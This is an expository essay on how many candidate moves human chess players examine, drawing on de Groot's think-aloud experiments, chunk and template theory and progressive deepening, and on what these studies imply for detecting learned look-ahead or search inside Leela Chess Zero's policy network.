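# How many candidate moves human chess players consider, and what that implies for search inside neural networks

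## Choosing a chess move, and looking for search inside a network

A candidate move in chess is a move that a player examines before deciding what to play. The rules usually allow thirty or more moves in a position, but strong players examine only a handful. Psychologists have studied how players select these moves since the 1930s, mostly by asking them to think aloud over a board. Machine-learning researchers now face a related problem, because some neural networks pick strong moves without an outside program to calculate variations, and researchers do not fully know how. Such a network may have learned to search by itself. If it has, the studies of human players give some idea of how many moves its search might include.

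### Legal moves and the game tree

White and Black take turns, and each tries to checkmate the other, which means attacking the enemy king so that it has no escape. Players count a turn by White and a turn by Black as one move, while writers on search call a single turn by one side a ply. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gives two more terms. A base move is one that the player can make immediately in the position on the board, as opposed to a move that comes up later in a calculated line. A node is a position that the player reaches while calculating. The game tree has a branch from the position on the board for each base move, a branch from each new node for each reply, and so on to the end of every possible game.

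The tree of possible moves widens very quickly. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965), the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot counted the legal moves in 350 positions, mostly from a published collection of games. The average is 20 on the first move, rises to about 40 around move 17, and then falls. Over a whole game, it is roughly 32. Only a check, a direct attack on the king, reduces the number drastically, to three or four on average.

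The position that de Groot used most in his experiments, position A, comes from a game he won in Amsterdam in 1936. White is to move and has 56 legal moves, which is unusually many. If every later position offers 30 legal moves, there are about 1.5 million lines of four plies and about 1.4 billion lines of six. De Groot's own analysis follows one line for 17 plies before White wins a piece, and a complete tree of that depth would hold more than 10^25 lines.

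The mathematician Claude Shannon applied the same arithmetic to whole games. According to The Spectator's *It's a knockout*, 30 legal moves for each side make 900 possibilities per full move, which Shannon rounded to 1,000. Over a typical game of 40 full moves, that gives 10^120 possible games. No computer can search that many, so a program can search only part of the tree. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon distinguished type A programs, which calculate every possibility to a limited depth, from type B programs, which follow only selected moves. Human players calculate a few positions a minute, so they can only search selectively, as type B programs do.

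### What counts as search

De Groot's record of the Estonian grandmaster Paul Keres choosing a move in position A is an example of selective search. Keres took six minutes. (Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row.) He considered moving a bishop to h6 and found it insufficient. He then considered capturing the bishop on c6 with a knight, which seemed to win a piece. Next he looked at capturing the knight on d5 with a bishop. His first reaction was "Nothing special", but he calculated Black's three ways of recapturing anyway. If Black recaptured with the knight, Black would lose a piece. If Black recaptured with the bishop, White's knight could move to d7 and win material. If Black recaptured with the pawn, Keres considered moving his queen to f3, looked a little further and judged that White would probably win. He played the capture on d5, which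 is also the best move according to de Groot's analysis.

Search proposes moves, follows their consequences, evaluates the resulting positions and chooses a move based on those evaluations. A player could also capture on d5 without calculating a single reply, because similar captures have worked in similar positions. The player would then have made a good choice by recognition, without search. An observer cannot tell from the move alone which of the two happened.

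A narrower term, look-ahead, means computing future moves and using them to choose the present one. A player who calculates one line and plays its first move has looked ahead, but has not compared that line with any other. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, where they suggest using the word "search" for comparing several lines of play.

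De Groot worked out what it would take to prove that the capture on d5 is White's best move. White needs a sufficient answer to every Black reply, and must also show that each of the other 55 moves allows Black at least one reply that holds White to a worse result. Players seldom complete such a proof, and de Groot explains why they can often do without it. If the opponent has a serious threat, a player can reject at a glance every move that ignores it. Quiet moves that hardly change the position can be rejected as a group. A player who sees a forced win may not consider the alternatives at all.

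Few chess moves survive careful analysis. De Groot defined a good move as one that such analysis cannot improve on, and applied this definition to one of his own tournament games. The positions had two good moves on average and never more than five, and about 40 per cent had only one. So a search can skip most legal moves without missing a good one, but it is hard to know which moves to skip.

### The think-aloud experiment

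De Groot began his experiments in 1938, as a psychology student in Amsterdam, when a tournament brought several of the world's best players to the Netherlands. He continued them in 1939 aboard the ships that took players to and from a team tournament in Buenos Aires, and resumed with Dutch players in 1943. His subjects included six grandmasters, among them the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, along with four masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five strong club players he classed as experts, and five weaker "class players". De Groot was also a subject in some sessions. Nineteen people worked on position A, but he gave most of the other positions to only one player each.

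The player turned away while de Groot set up an unfamiliar position from a real game, then turned back and had to find a move as if the game were their own. De Groot asked each player to "do all of your thinking out loud, insofar as is possible", and stressed that failed attempts mattered to him as much as correct ones. He sat across the board, as an opponent would, and spoke mainly when a long silence suggested that the player had forgotten to report. The session ended only when the player made a move on the board, which mattered because quite a few players announced a move and then went on thinking.

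De Groot had no tape recorder, so he wrote down the players' words by hand, as literally as he could. Such a transcript is called a think-aloud protocol. An average session lasted about 15 minutes and filled 36 typewritten lines. From each protocol he listed, in order, the base moves from which the player had started to calculate. He did not count moves that the player mentioned while getting to know the position but never investigated.

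A protocol is an incomplete record of thought. Euwe felt that his gave a fair picture of how he normally chose a move, but the grandmaster Salo Flohr found it very hard to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. Players may not have mentioned moves that they saw and rejected in half a second, so counts taken from the protocols cover only the moves they examined deliberately enough to talk about. Unlike in a tournament, there was also no clock and no opponent, and de Groot thought that the grandmasters in particular did not try as hard as they would have in a serious game.

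Gobet repeated the experiment with position A in 1986, using 48 Swiss players and an audio recorder. He grouped the players by Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, which is based on a player's results. A difference of 200 points equals one standard deviation of skill. His masters were rated 2200 to 2450, his experts 2000 to 2200, and his two groups of class players 1600 to 2000. Grandmasters are usually above 2500. De Groot's players had titles instead of ratings, but Gobet considers the masters and experts in the two studies roughly comparable.

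### What a policy network computes

A policy network is a neural network that takes a chess position as input and gives a probability to every legal move. Researchers looking for signs of look-ahead have most closely examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess-playing program (an *engine*) built around neural networks. This policy network is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

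Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares of the board the way a language model treats a chunk of text. It starts with a list of numbers for each square that encodes what stands there. Each layer updates all 64 lists, partly by passing information between squares. After the last layer, the network computes a score for each possible move from the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. It discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A move with score z gets a probability of e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all legal moves. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

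The original network also receives earlier positions of the game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that Jenner and colleagues adjusted it to use only the current position, to make experiments on its inner workings easier, and that this did not reduce its performance.

In normal use, Leela chooses a move by combining the policy network with an explicit search program, which builds part of the game tree node by node. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the parts fit together. The policy probabilities determine which moves the search explores first. A separate output of the same network, the value head, predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. Moves with a high initial probability or a good predicted result receive more visits, and the engine plays the move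 from the current position with the most visits. This is search in the full sense, and anyone can see which moves it examined, because the program keeps the tree in memory.

Researchers can also switch off the search program and play the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. The network still plays well. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 on the chess server Lichess, using one forward pass per move. Sandmann and colleagues measured lower Lichess ratings, between about 2100 and 2300 depending on the time limit, with some randomness added to the opening moves. Lichess rates players against its own pool, so these ratings don't translate directly into tournament ratings, but they are all far above a beginner's level.

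### Why the number of moves matters

Since nothing outside the network calculates, its strength must come from within. The network may have stored a very large number of rules of thumb and recognise which move suits a position, or its layers may work through future moves in some form. The training gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the policy learns to reproduce the share of visits that the external search gave to each base move. If 60 per cent of the search's visits went to one move, the network should give that move a probability of 0.6. Training thus pushes the network to predict in one pass what a search found by visiting many positions. The network might do this through a compact search of its own or through better pattern recognition.

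Jenner and colleagues studied the question because an answer would help researchers understand what neural networks can do and predict what later ones will do. They also mention a concern from AI safety research that networks which learn to optimise internally could bring new risks, and suggest that chess networks might be a place to study this on a small scale. They found evidence that Leela's network represents and uses future moves, but they did not test whether it compares several lines.

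The number of candidate moves a network considers helps determine whether it is searching or only looking ahead. A candidate, for a network or a person, is a move whose consequences it works out. A network that follows the consequences of one base move looks ahead without searching, in the sense used here. One that did the same for all 56 moves in position A would resemble Shannon's type A program. Skilled people fall between these extremes, much closer to one move than to 56. The output probabilities don't show how many candidates a network considers, because a network that relied only on pattern recognition would also assign a probability to each of the 56 moves.

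If skilled human search examines few moves, the number one should expect to find in a network that searches competently depends on whether one counts all the moves examined during a decision or only those under consideration at one moment. One of de Groot's class players spent 16 minutes on position A and started calculating ten times. The first three starts were from the same knight capture on d5. The player then tried a pawn move and a rook move, went back to the knight capture, tried a bishop move, returned to the pawn move, and looked twice more at the bishop move before playing it. The player examined four different moves in all. Three were under consideration during the look at the rook move, because the player would later return to both the knight capture and the pawn move. By the last two starts, only the bishop move was left.

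Where the player took 16 minutes, a network makes a single pass through 15 layers, however hard the position is. It need not consider moves one after another as a person does, and could process several in parallel. Both counts still make sense, as the number of base moves the network works out anywhere in the pass and the number it holds at a given layer. An experimenter who finds two moves at one layer has measured the second quantity, and should compare it with the number of moves a player keeps open at one time, not with the total in a protocol.

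## How a position suggests its first candidate moves

In position A, players must think of a few moves to examine without trying all 56 legal ones. The leading explanation in psychology is that they recognise arrangements of pieces from earlier games and remember the moves and plans that went with them. This happens quickly and largely outside awareness, so psychologists have had to supplement think-aloud protocols with memory tests and computer models.

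### The first phase

De Groot found that players usually familiarize themselves with a position before they start calculating, and mention possible moves as they do so. He called this the first phase. Its length depends on the position, but *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) gives averages of 3.1 minutes for de Groot's sample and 2.3 minutes for Gobet's. De Groot's players spent about a fifth of an average session on this phase.

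Strong players take in the main features of a position within seconds. De Groot showed positions to four players, including himself, for a few seconds each and asked them to recall where the pieces stood. Euwe and de Groot scored 93 per cent, an expert 68 per cent and a club player 51 per cent, according to Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* recounts de Groot's conclusion that Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

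Four players are a very small sample, and remembering where the pieces stand is different from understanding the position. Chassy and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with 63 players rated from about 2000 to above 2800. They showed the players 56 positions from professional games. Each position disappeared after five seconds, and the player then judged who stood better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared these judgements with those of a strong chess program. Differences in rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the players' errors. Five seconds is a small fraction of the normal first phase and leaves no time for extensive calculation.

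Players also judged positions with about 16 pieces more accurately than positions with about 25. Chassy and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that if players build up their view of a position from smaller familiar parts, they would take longer to find those parts on a crowded board.

### Chunks

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to identify these parts. They tested a master, a class A player (a good club player) and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With middlegame positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage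 evidently came from remembering arrangements that occur in real games, not from a better memory in general.

People can hold only a few items in short-term memory. Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master has room for about five items and can recall 20 pieces, each item must be a group of four or five pieces, which they called a chunk. A typical chunk is a castled king with the rook and pawns around it.

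To find where one chunk ends and the next begins, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that remained in view, and filmed them. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance. The researchers therefore treated a longer pause in the memory test as the boundary between two chunks.

Chase and Simon underestimated the size of chunks because their players could pick up only as many pieces as fit in one hand. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports that when players later rebuilt positions on a computer, masters and grandmasters had chunks of up to 17 pieces on average. *Chunks in expert memory* adds that the original theory overestimated how many chunks people hold at once, and that even four may be too many. Strong players also turned out to have a small advantage on random boards.

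A chunk can bring a move to mind because the player has learned the two together. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy give the example of a pawn structure near the king that reminds a player to consider attacking with a bishop sacrifice. The player may once have needed a long calculation to find this idea, but now remembers it on seeing the pawns. The move has often worked in similar positions but may be wrong in this one, so the player has reason to examine it before playing it.

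The British psychologist Dennis Holding doubted that chunks could suggest candidate moves. He argued that most chunks consist of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that chunks are too small to be informative. Gobet and Simon replied that players who think aloud often comment on the pawn structure and on moves that suit it, and that even a small chunk can suggest a good move in a tactical position. But they accepted that in the original theory, chunks were too small and learning was too slow to explain what masters remember after seeing a position for a few seconds.

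### Templates

Gobet and Simon revised the theory by adding templates, which develop from chunks that a player meets often. A template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. The core might contain the pawns and castled king that a certain opening usually produces, while a slot records which of two squares a knight occupies. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second. A master who recognises the opening can therefore store an unfamiliar position in the five seconds that a memory test allows.

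Templates also carry more useful information than small chunks. They can remind a player of plans, typical moves, and which side such positions usually favour.

Gobet and Simon built much of the theory into a computer program called CHREST, which learns its chunks and templates from a large collection of master games. Gobet and Chassy describe how it perceives a position:

1. A simulated eye looks at one square and takes in the pieces up to two squares away in each direction, an area of at most 25 squares.
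2. The program runs these pieces through a series of tests, such as whether there is a white pawn on f2, until it reaches a chunk in its memory.
3. It places a pointer to the chunk in a short-term store, which has room for three, and reconstructs the pieces in a "mind's eye", where it can also work out how they might move.
4. It uses the largest chunk found so far to decide where to look next, usually at a square where one more piece would complete a larger known pattern.

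The program's simulated eye rests on each spot for an average of 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters. A master can therefore look at about 19 spots in five seconds.

Gobet and Chassy assume that people are aware of what is in short-term memory and the mind's eye, but not of the process of recognition. If this is right, players who think aloud can report a move that occurred to them but often can't explain why they thought of it.

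The best support for the theory comes from players who specialise. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* compared how players handled positions from their own area and from outside it. In their own area, they solved problems about as well as players 200 Elo points stronger, and they searched more deeply and less broadly than they did outside it. General skill can't explain this difference, since the same players handled both kinds of position. Knowing a type of position evidently helps a player settle on fewer moves.

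A 1982 experiment by Holding and Robert Reynolds is harder to explain by pattern recognition. The players saw random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. Stronger players remembered them no better but searched more effectively for the best move. Gobet and Simon answer that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while calculating, so a memory test on the starting position misses part of what recognition contributes. This is plausible, because a few sensible moves can make a random position look more normal, but Holding and Reynolds did not measure it. Given their result, some skill in finding moves may not depend on recognising the position on the board.

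### Programs that propose moves

CHREST recognises and remembers positions but does not choose moves. A related program, CHUMP, learns to associate patterns of pieces with the moves that masters played. In a new position, it may recognise several patterns associated with different moves. It scores each move by how many of these patterns are linked to it and how often the move accompanied them in training. These scores are a simpler version of the probabilities that a policy network gives to moves.

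This scoring rule addresses an objection by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who argued that expert intuition takes in a situation as a whole. They pointed out that a position contains several chunks, each of which could suggest a move, and that the theory did not explain how a player chooses among these moves. Several suggestions help a player who intends to calculate, because they provide a short list of candidates. CHUMP could not calculate, so it played its highest-scoring move, and it played poorly. Gobet and Chassy note that it also lacked much of what experts know, such as plans and tactical ideas, so its poor play does not show how well a program could play by recognition alone.

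*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997) presents SEARCH, a model that combines recognition with calculation. SEARCH simulates how deeply a player with a given number of chunks and templates would search and how many moves they would consider per minute, but it does not play chess. In the model, each mental operation takes a certain time, and the player's image of an imagined position becomes less clear.

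The simulated player gets moves from templates, chunks and heuristics (general rules of thumb), in proportions that depend on its skill. With 150,000 chunks, which Gobet takes as roughly grandmaster level, templates supply 62 per cent of the moves, chunks 23 per cent and heuristics 15 per cent, so recognition accounts for 85 per cent. These figures cover moves throughout the search, not only base moves. They follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in grandmasters.

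Recognizing patterns can make a player's search deeper or shallower. It brings moves to mind automatically, which makes it easier to continue a line, but it also lets the player judge how good a position is, which makes it less necessary to continue. In the simulations, average depth D follows a power function of skill S, D = aS^b, where a and b are constants. This agrees with the slight difference in depth between stronger and weaker human players.

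Templates also let the simulated player store information in long-term memory quickly, think in terms of types of position as well as single moves, and restore details that have faded from the mind's eye.

### How good the first move is

If recognition works well, the first move that comes to mind should usually be a decent one. Gobet and Chassy report that Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) found it was usually good enough, in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found something similar in handball in 2003 and proposed a rule called "take the first", in which experienced people think of the best options first, stop after a few, and tend to choose the first. The handball players stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60 per cent of the time.

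*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy et al., 2022) tested the rule in chess with 34 players, most of them from a European university championship. Ten were masters (rated 2400 or higher), 14 were experts (2000 to 2399), and ten were "advanced" players (below 2000). Each player saw four positions, two that called for tactics (short-term calculation) and two that called for a long-term plan. Players had 15 seconds to write down the move they thought best, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, rated the moves from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move).

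The masters' first candidate was significantly better than their second and third, as the rule predicts. The experts and advanced players showed no such order, though many of them did not list three moves, which made an order harder to detect. The 34 players came up with about eight different first choices per position, so what comes to mind first depends on the player as well as the position.

In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 92 players, most of them weaker than the masters in the first study. Their first moves were not reliably better than their later ones, and they chose the first move in the end only 37.3 per cent of the time. Raab and colleagues take this as a sign that the players relied on the rule, but the players listed only two or three moves on average, and picking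 one of those at random would mean keeping the first about a third to half of the time. The experiment gives little reason to think that the first move is special for players at this level.

### What further thought adds

In the 2022 experiment, the average rating of the chosen moves rose from 3.05 after 15 seconds to 3.36 after the four minutes of calculation. The improvement came from the experts and advanced players, while the masters' quick choices were as good as their slow ones. This is suggestive, but it rests on ten masters, four positions and a coarse scale, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

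The weaker players in the replication seem to have gained more. Their average rating rose from 2.32 to 2.93. Raab and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quick choices were no worse than considered ones, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

Moxley and colleagues had already found in 2012 that players benefit from thinking longer. They gave players five minutes per position and compared the first move each player mentioned with the one finally chosen. Stronger players mentioned better moves from the start, but in complex positions players of all levels tended to improve on their first idea. Chassy and colleagues report that the quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 per cent of the differences in rating, and the quality of the final move for 15.2 per cent. Much of the difference between stronger and weaker players therefore appeared only after further thought. The stronger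 group averaged a rating of 2194, so the experiment does not show whether grandmasters benefit as much.

Chassy and colleagues also point out that Moxley's players named their first move after the first phase. A move that a player names after two minutes of looking over the position may not be the first that came to mind, so the experiment may understate how much players gain from thinking beyond their first impression.

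Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often the same grandmasters blundered in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. They defined a blunder as a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than a computer's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst concluded that calculation matters more than the recognition theory allows. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that if calculation were the main source of strength, cutting the time to a sixth should have caused a larger increase in blunders.

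Gobet also cites the former world champion Garry Kasparov, whose median performance was 2682 Elo when he played four to eight members of a national team at once. That is still the level of a very strong grandmaster, even though he had little time for each move. But Gobet acknowledges that top players lose more often through small errors than through blunders, and a count of blunders misses the small errors. The evidence supports the view that players find moves good enough for strong play through recognition, then correct some of them through calculation.

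### When a familiar move hides a better one

Calculation can correct a bad first idea only if the player thinks of an alternative. In the 1940s, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-jug problems that the same method could solve, followed by one that needed a different method. According to ChessBase, many declared the last problem impossible, although people who had not seen the earlier ones solved it easily. Luchins called this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

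Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet looked for the same effect in chess. In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), they gave players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar solution and missed the better one.

The researchers then recorded experts' eye movements to find out why. The first idea drew the players' attention to the parts of the board relevant to it and away from the rest, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*). In CHREST, too, the largest chunk found so far determines where the eye goes next. That speeds up recognition when the chunk is relevant, but could delay finding anything unrelated to it.

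The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found a similar preference in 1990. Players in his study tended to choose a well-known route to checkmate even when an unusual one was shorter.

Recognition can also make a player undervalue a good move that comes to mind, as Keres at first undervalued the winning capture in position A. Exeter Chess Club says the capture goes slightly against general principles, and that Black's position does not initially look vulnerable.

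A player may therefore consider only a few candidates because they recognised the moves that matter, or because they fixed on one idea and stopped seeing others. The number of moves in a protocol does not show which of these happened.

### Listing all the candidates first

The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov recommended a method that might guard against this. In *Think Like a Grandmaster*, he advised players to identify all the candidate moves before calculating any of them, a job he insisted "cannot be done piecemeal", and then to examine each branch of the tree exactly once.

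Exeter Chess Club objects that Kotov was already a strong player when he adopted the method, that other strong players do not use it, and that it suits only positions with a lot of tactics. The eye-movement results suggest another problem, since players who try to list alternatives may still be looking at the squares that matter for their first idea.

De Groot's protocols look different from what Kotov recommended. Keres came to the winning capture third, and the class player with ten starts reached the bishop move only at the seventh. The players may have noticed these moves during the first phase and left them for later, so the protocols do not prove that the moves were new to them.

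The replication by Raab and colleagues separates the two stages more clearly. Players entered an average of 1.89 alternative moves per position under time pressure, then added another 0.53 in the longer stage that followed.

Recognition during calculation helps explain why players think of some candidate moves late. Gobet and Simon stress that players can recognize new patterns in each position they imagine, and that these patterns suggest further moves. Most of these moves belong to the line the player is calculating, but some can suggest a new candidate in the position on the board. If an attack fails because one enemy piece defends against it, for example, the player may think of capturing that piece first.

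A new idea of this kind can also change the value of a move the player has already analyzed, which is a good reason to ignore Kotov's rule against examining the same move twice.

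## How candidates are examined by progressive deepening

De Groot's players kept returning to moves they had already examined, although Kotov told players to examine each branch of the tree exactly once. They calculated from a move for a minute or two, switched to another, and later returned to the first and followed it further. De Groot called this progressive deepening. The term also covers widening, because a player who returns to a move often considers replies they had passed over.

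De Groot divided each protocol into episodes, which he called fresh starts, each a stretch of calculation that begins from a base move. A change of base move is easy to see in a transcript. A second start from the same move is harder to identify, because players also repeat a move just to keep their place in a variation. De Groot counted a new episode only if the player's view of the problem had changed in the meantime. He looked for signs of this in a new judgement of the position, a general remark between two calculations, or a pause.

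Players often use these breaks to reassess the position. The Dutch master Nico Cortlever broke off one calculation to conclude, "I do not stand well after all", and later remarked that any move that did nothing with his rook was too passive. Such judgments can change what the player looks for next.

### The four phases

A long session has four phases, and players generally want more evidence before dropping a move in the later phases than in the earlier ones.

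In the first phase, orientation, players may pass over a promising move because they are still finding out what the position offers. During exploration, they try several moves, following one or two sample variations for each a short way. One disappointing variation can be enough to put a move aside. By the investigation phase, players know better what they want. They calculate more variations, follow them further, and try to repair a move before giving it up. In the proof phase, they usually have a favourite and try to convince themselves that it works against the opponent's replies and that no other move is better.

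In about 85 per cent of the protocols, players chose the last move they examined. In the rest, they finished by ruling out another move.

De Groot drew the tree of Cortlever's protocol phase by phase to show how it grew. Cortlever had Black in a difficult position (position B) and spent 15 minutes deciding whether to block White's pawns or attack White's king. The table gives his moves in modern notation, where K, R and B stand for king, rook and bishop, and a square alone means a pawn move.

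| Phase | Moves from which Cortlever calculated, in order | What he did with the rook move Rb8 |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | None yet, though he mentioned Kf8 and Rb8 as examples of a plan | Looked 3 plies ahead |
| Exploration | Kf8, h5, Rb8, Kf8, Bg5, Rb8, Rb8 | Looked up to 5 plies ahead |
| Investigation | Bg5, h5, Rd8, Rb8 | Looked 9 plies ahead, skipping one White move |
| Proof | Rb8, Bd2, a5 | Checked another White defence, then ruled out other moves |

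Cortlever made 14 starts from seven different moves. Five of the starts were from Rb8, the move he played. He explored the other moves less deeply. He dismissed Bg5 on sight during exploration and followed it for only three plies when he came back to it. He tried Bd2 and a5 only at the end, to make sure he was not missing anything better.

Shorter sessions show less of this structure. De Groot also had the whole transcript in front of him when he decided where each phase began, so the phases are his description of how a typical session develops. Another reader might draw the boundaries elsewhere.

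### What counts as a good enough result

Whether a player is satisfied with a line depends on what they hoped to find. De Groot used the term "maximal expectancy" for the best result a player thinks the position might offer. A line that leads to a good position can still disappoint a player looking for a forced win.

The master Salo Landau's analysis of position A is a clear example. Landau saw within about ten seconds that White stood better. De Groot rates this judgement as 8, on a scale where 9 or 10 means a won position. He puts Landau's maximal expectancy at 9 or 10, because the position was complicated and might contain a win. Landau first considered capturing the knight on d5 with his bishop. He saw that Black would have to recapture with a pawn, and remarked that "one doesn't get very far with that either".

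Landau then calculated several knight captures and concluded, "There is no decisive combination." He tried two ordinary attacking moves, which did not satisfy him either. He then returned to the bishop capture with lower expectations. He reached the same position as before, but now said that it gave White the advantage, and he chose the move.

De Groot assigned the ratings himself, because Landau never gave a number. But Landau went barely further along the main line on his second look than on his first, so a change in what he was hoping for explains his new verdict better than a discovery does. De Groot doubted that players compare two numbers in their heads. Players call results pleasant, annoying or unsatisfactory, which suggests they have a feeling for how good a result should be.

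The expectancy also helps players catch mistakes. If a line turns out much better or worse than expected, they suspect an error and check it. They are less likely to notice two errors that cancel out, such as a weak move for each side, because the result looks normal. A player who underestimates the position may also stop searching before finding a win.

### When a player drops a move

A result below the maximal expectancy gives the player a reason to drop a move, but the player must also trust the result. De Groot names four things that make it more convincing:

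- The player has calculated many of the relevant variations.
- The result falls far short. The loss of a piece is more convincing than the loss of a slight positional advantage.
- The line ends in a quiet position, with no captures or serious threats left, which the player can judge with some confidence.
- The player is sure of the expectancy itself. Someone who hopes for a win without really believing in one will not easily throw away a move that gives a good position.

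How convincing the result has to be depends on the phase, on the player's skill and energy, and on the risk. Players quickly drop a move that can gain little and might lose the game. They also put off moves that would take a lot of calculation. One master working on position A thought that the bishop capture on d5, which was the best move, left White better, but he temporarily set it aside to try a bishop move to h6. He explained afterwards that if the move to h6 proved stronger, he would not have to work out all the variations of the capture.

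A good result can also lead a player to stop examining a move. If the move gives an advantage easily, the player may keep it in reserve and examine other moves in the hope of a bigger advantage.

Players seldom complete the analysis even in the proof phase. They leave out replies that could matter and judge the rest by impression. De Groot did not think this unreasonable, since a thorough proof takes time that a player may need later in the game.

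### What the player tries next

When a line disappoints, players tend to make the smallest change first. De Groot drew up an order of priority:

1. Try a different continuation for oneself in the same line.
2. Turn to another base move that serves the same plan and is already in reserve.
3. Try a base move suggested by the way the last one failed.
4. Look around for any other base move that serves the plan.
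5. Go back to the move that fell least short of expectations.
6. Give up the plan for another one already in reserve.
7. Modify the old plan.
8. Look for an entirely new plan.
9. Go back to the best plan so far.
10. Rethink what the position can offer, then either investigate more deeply or review the results and choose.

The player may lower the maximal expectancy at the sixth step, and is likely to do so from the seventh on. No protocol contains all ten steps one after another. The order applies only while the player is looking for a good move. In the proof phase, a player who finds that a rival candidate move is bad has succeeded, and has no reason to try to improve it.

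A player can therefore return to a dropped move because the alternatives are worse, as Landau did. Players also go back because they have found an error in their earlier calculation, have thought of an improvement, or want to check the move again before playing it. De Groot worked out the order of priority from the same protocols it describes, and did not test it on new ones.

### Counting the returns

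De Groot measured how often players returned with a few simple counts. N is the number of episodes. If a player has several episodes in a row on the same move, they form one run, and n is the number of runs. The number of different moves examined is n₀. Two subtractions then give the number of reinvestigations:

- c = N − n counts the immediate ones, where the player starts again from the same move without trying another in between.
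- r = n − n₀ counts the non-immediate ones, where the player leaves a move and later comes back to it.

Together they give N − n₀ = c + r, the total number of returns.

The class player who made ten starts on position A before choosing a bishop move provides a worked example. De Groot labels the protocol (C2; A) and gives each move a letter. Here c is the knight capture on d5, f a pawn move, l a rook move and e the bishop move to h6. (The letter c in this code has nothing to do with the count c.) The sequence is:

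c-c-c-f-l-c-e-f-e-e

There are ten letters, so N = 10. The runs are c-c-c, f, l, c, e, f and e-e, so n = 7. Four different letters occur, so n₀ = 4. The player therefore made 10 − 7 = 3 immediate reinvestigations, two in the opening run and one in the final pair. The player also made 7 − 4 = 3 non-immediate reinvestigations, returning to the knight capture, the pawn move and the bishop move. The bishop move the player finally played does not count as an episode.

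In 44 of 46 protocols, the player returned at least once to a move already examined. Players averaged 2.4 immediate and 1.9 non-immediate reinvestigations per protocol, which together roughly equal the number of different moves they examined. Counting each episode as a separate candidate would therefore give almost twice the true number.

Players immediately reinvestigated a move in 40 of the 46 protocols, and in 29 they came back to a move after leaving it. In about a third of the protocols, the player took up at least one move on three or more separate occasions. Cortlever made the most returns, with 21 episodes on only seven moves in one session.

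Players averaged 1.4 non-immediate reinvestigations in position A, which has a clear best move, and 3.8 in position C, where they had to weigh several moves with no clear solution. All six players came back to an earlier move in the first part of position B. Only five players worked on position C, but the difference between A and C fits de Groot's view that players return to moves because the decision is hard.

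Weaker players rarely went back to a move they had left. De Groot took this as evidence against the idea that players repeat themselves because they forget what they found or cannot make up their minds, since weaker players should then return most. One of the women's champions, whom he counted among the weaker players, spent 28 minutes on position A and examined nine moves. She looked twice at the last one, which she played, and never went back to the others. De Groot considered this a weakness in how she organised her thinking.

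The evidence for a difference in skill is limited, however, because De Groot illustrates it mainly with this one player's four protocols. The class player in the worked example made three non-immediate returns, about twice the average for position A.

### One protocol treated as a program

De Groot described the maximal expectancy and the order of line, move and plan in *Het denken van den schaker* (1946), the Dutch original of his book. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) dates the first full working chess program to 1958, so De Groot cannot have modelled his account on chess programs. The account is nevertheless detailed enough to compare with one.

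In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (1964), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program themselves, analysed a tape recording of a college club player choosing a move in position A. The player, who was weaker than Class A, thought for almost 17 minutes and mentioned or clearly implied 64 positions. Newell and Simon divided the session into 25 episodes and counted 23 starts from only eight base moves.

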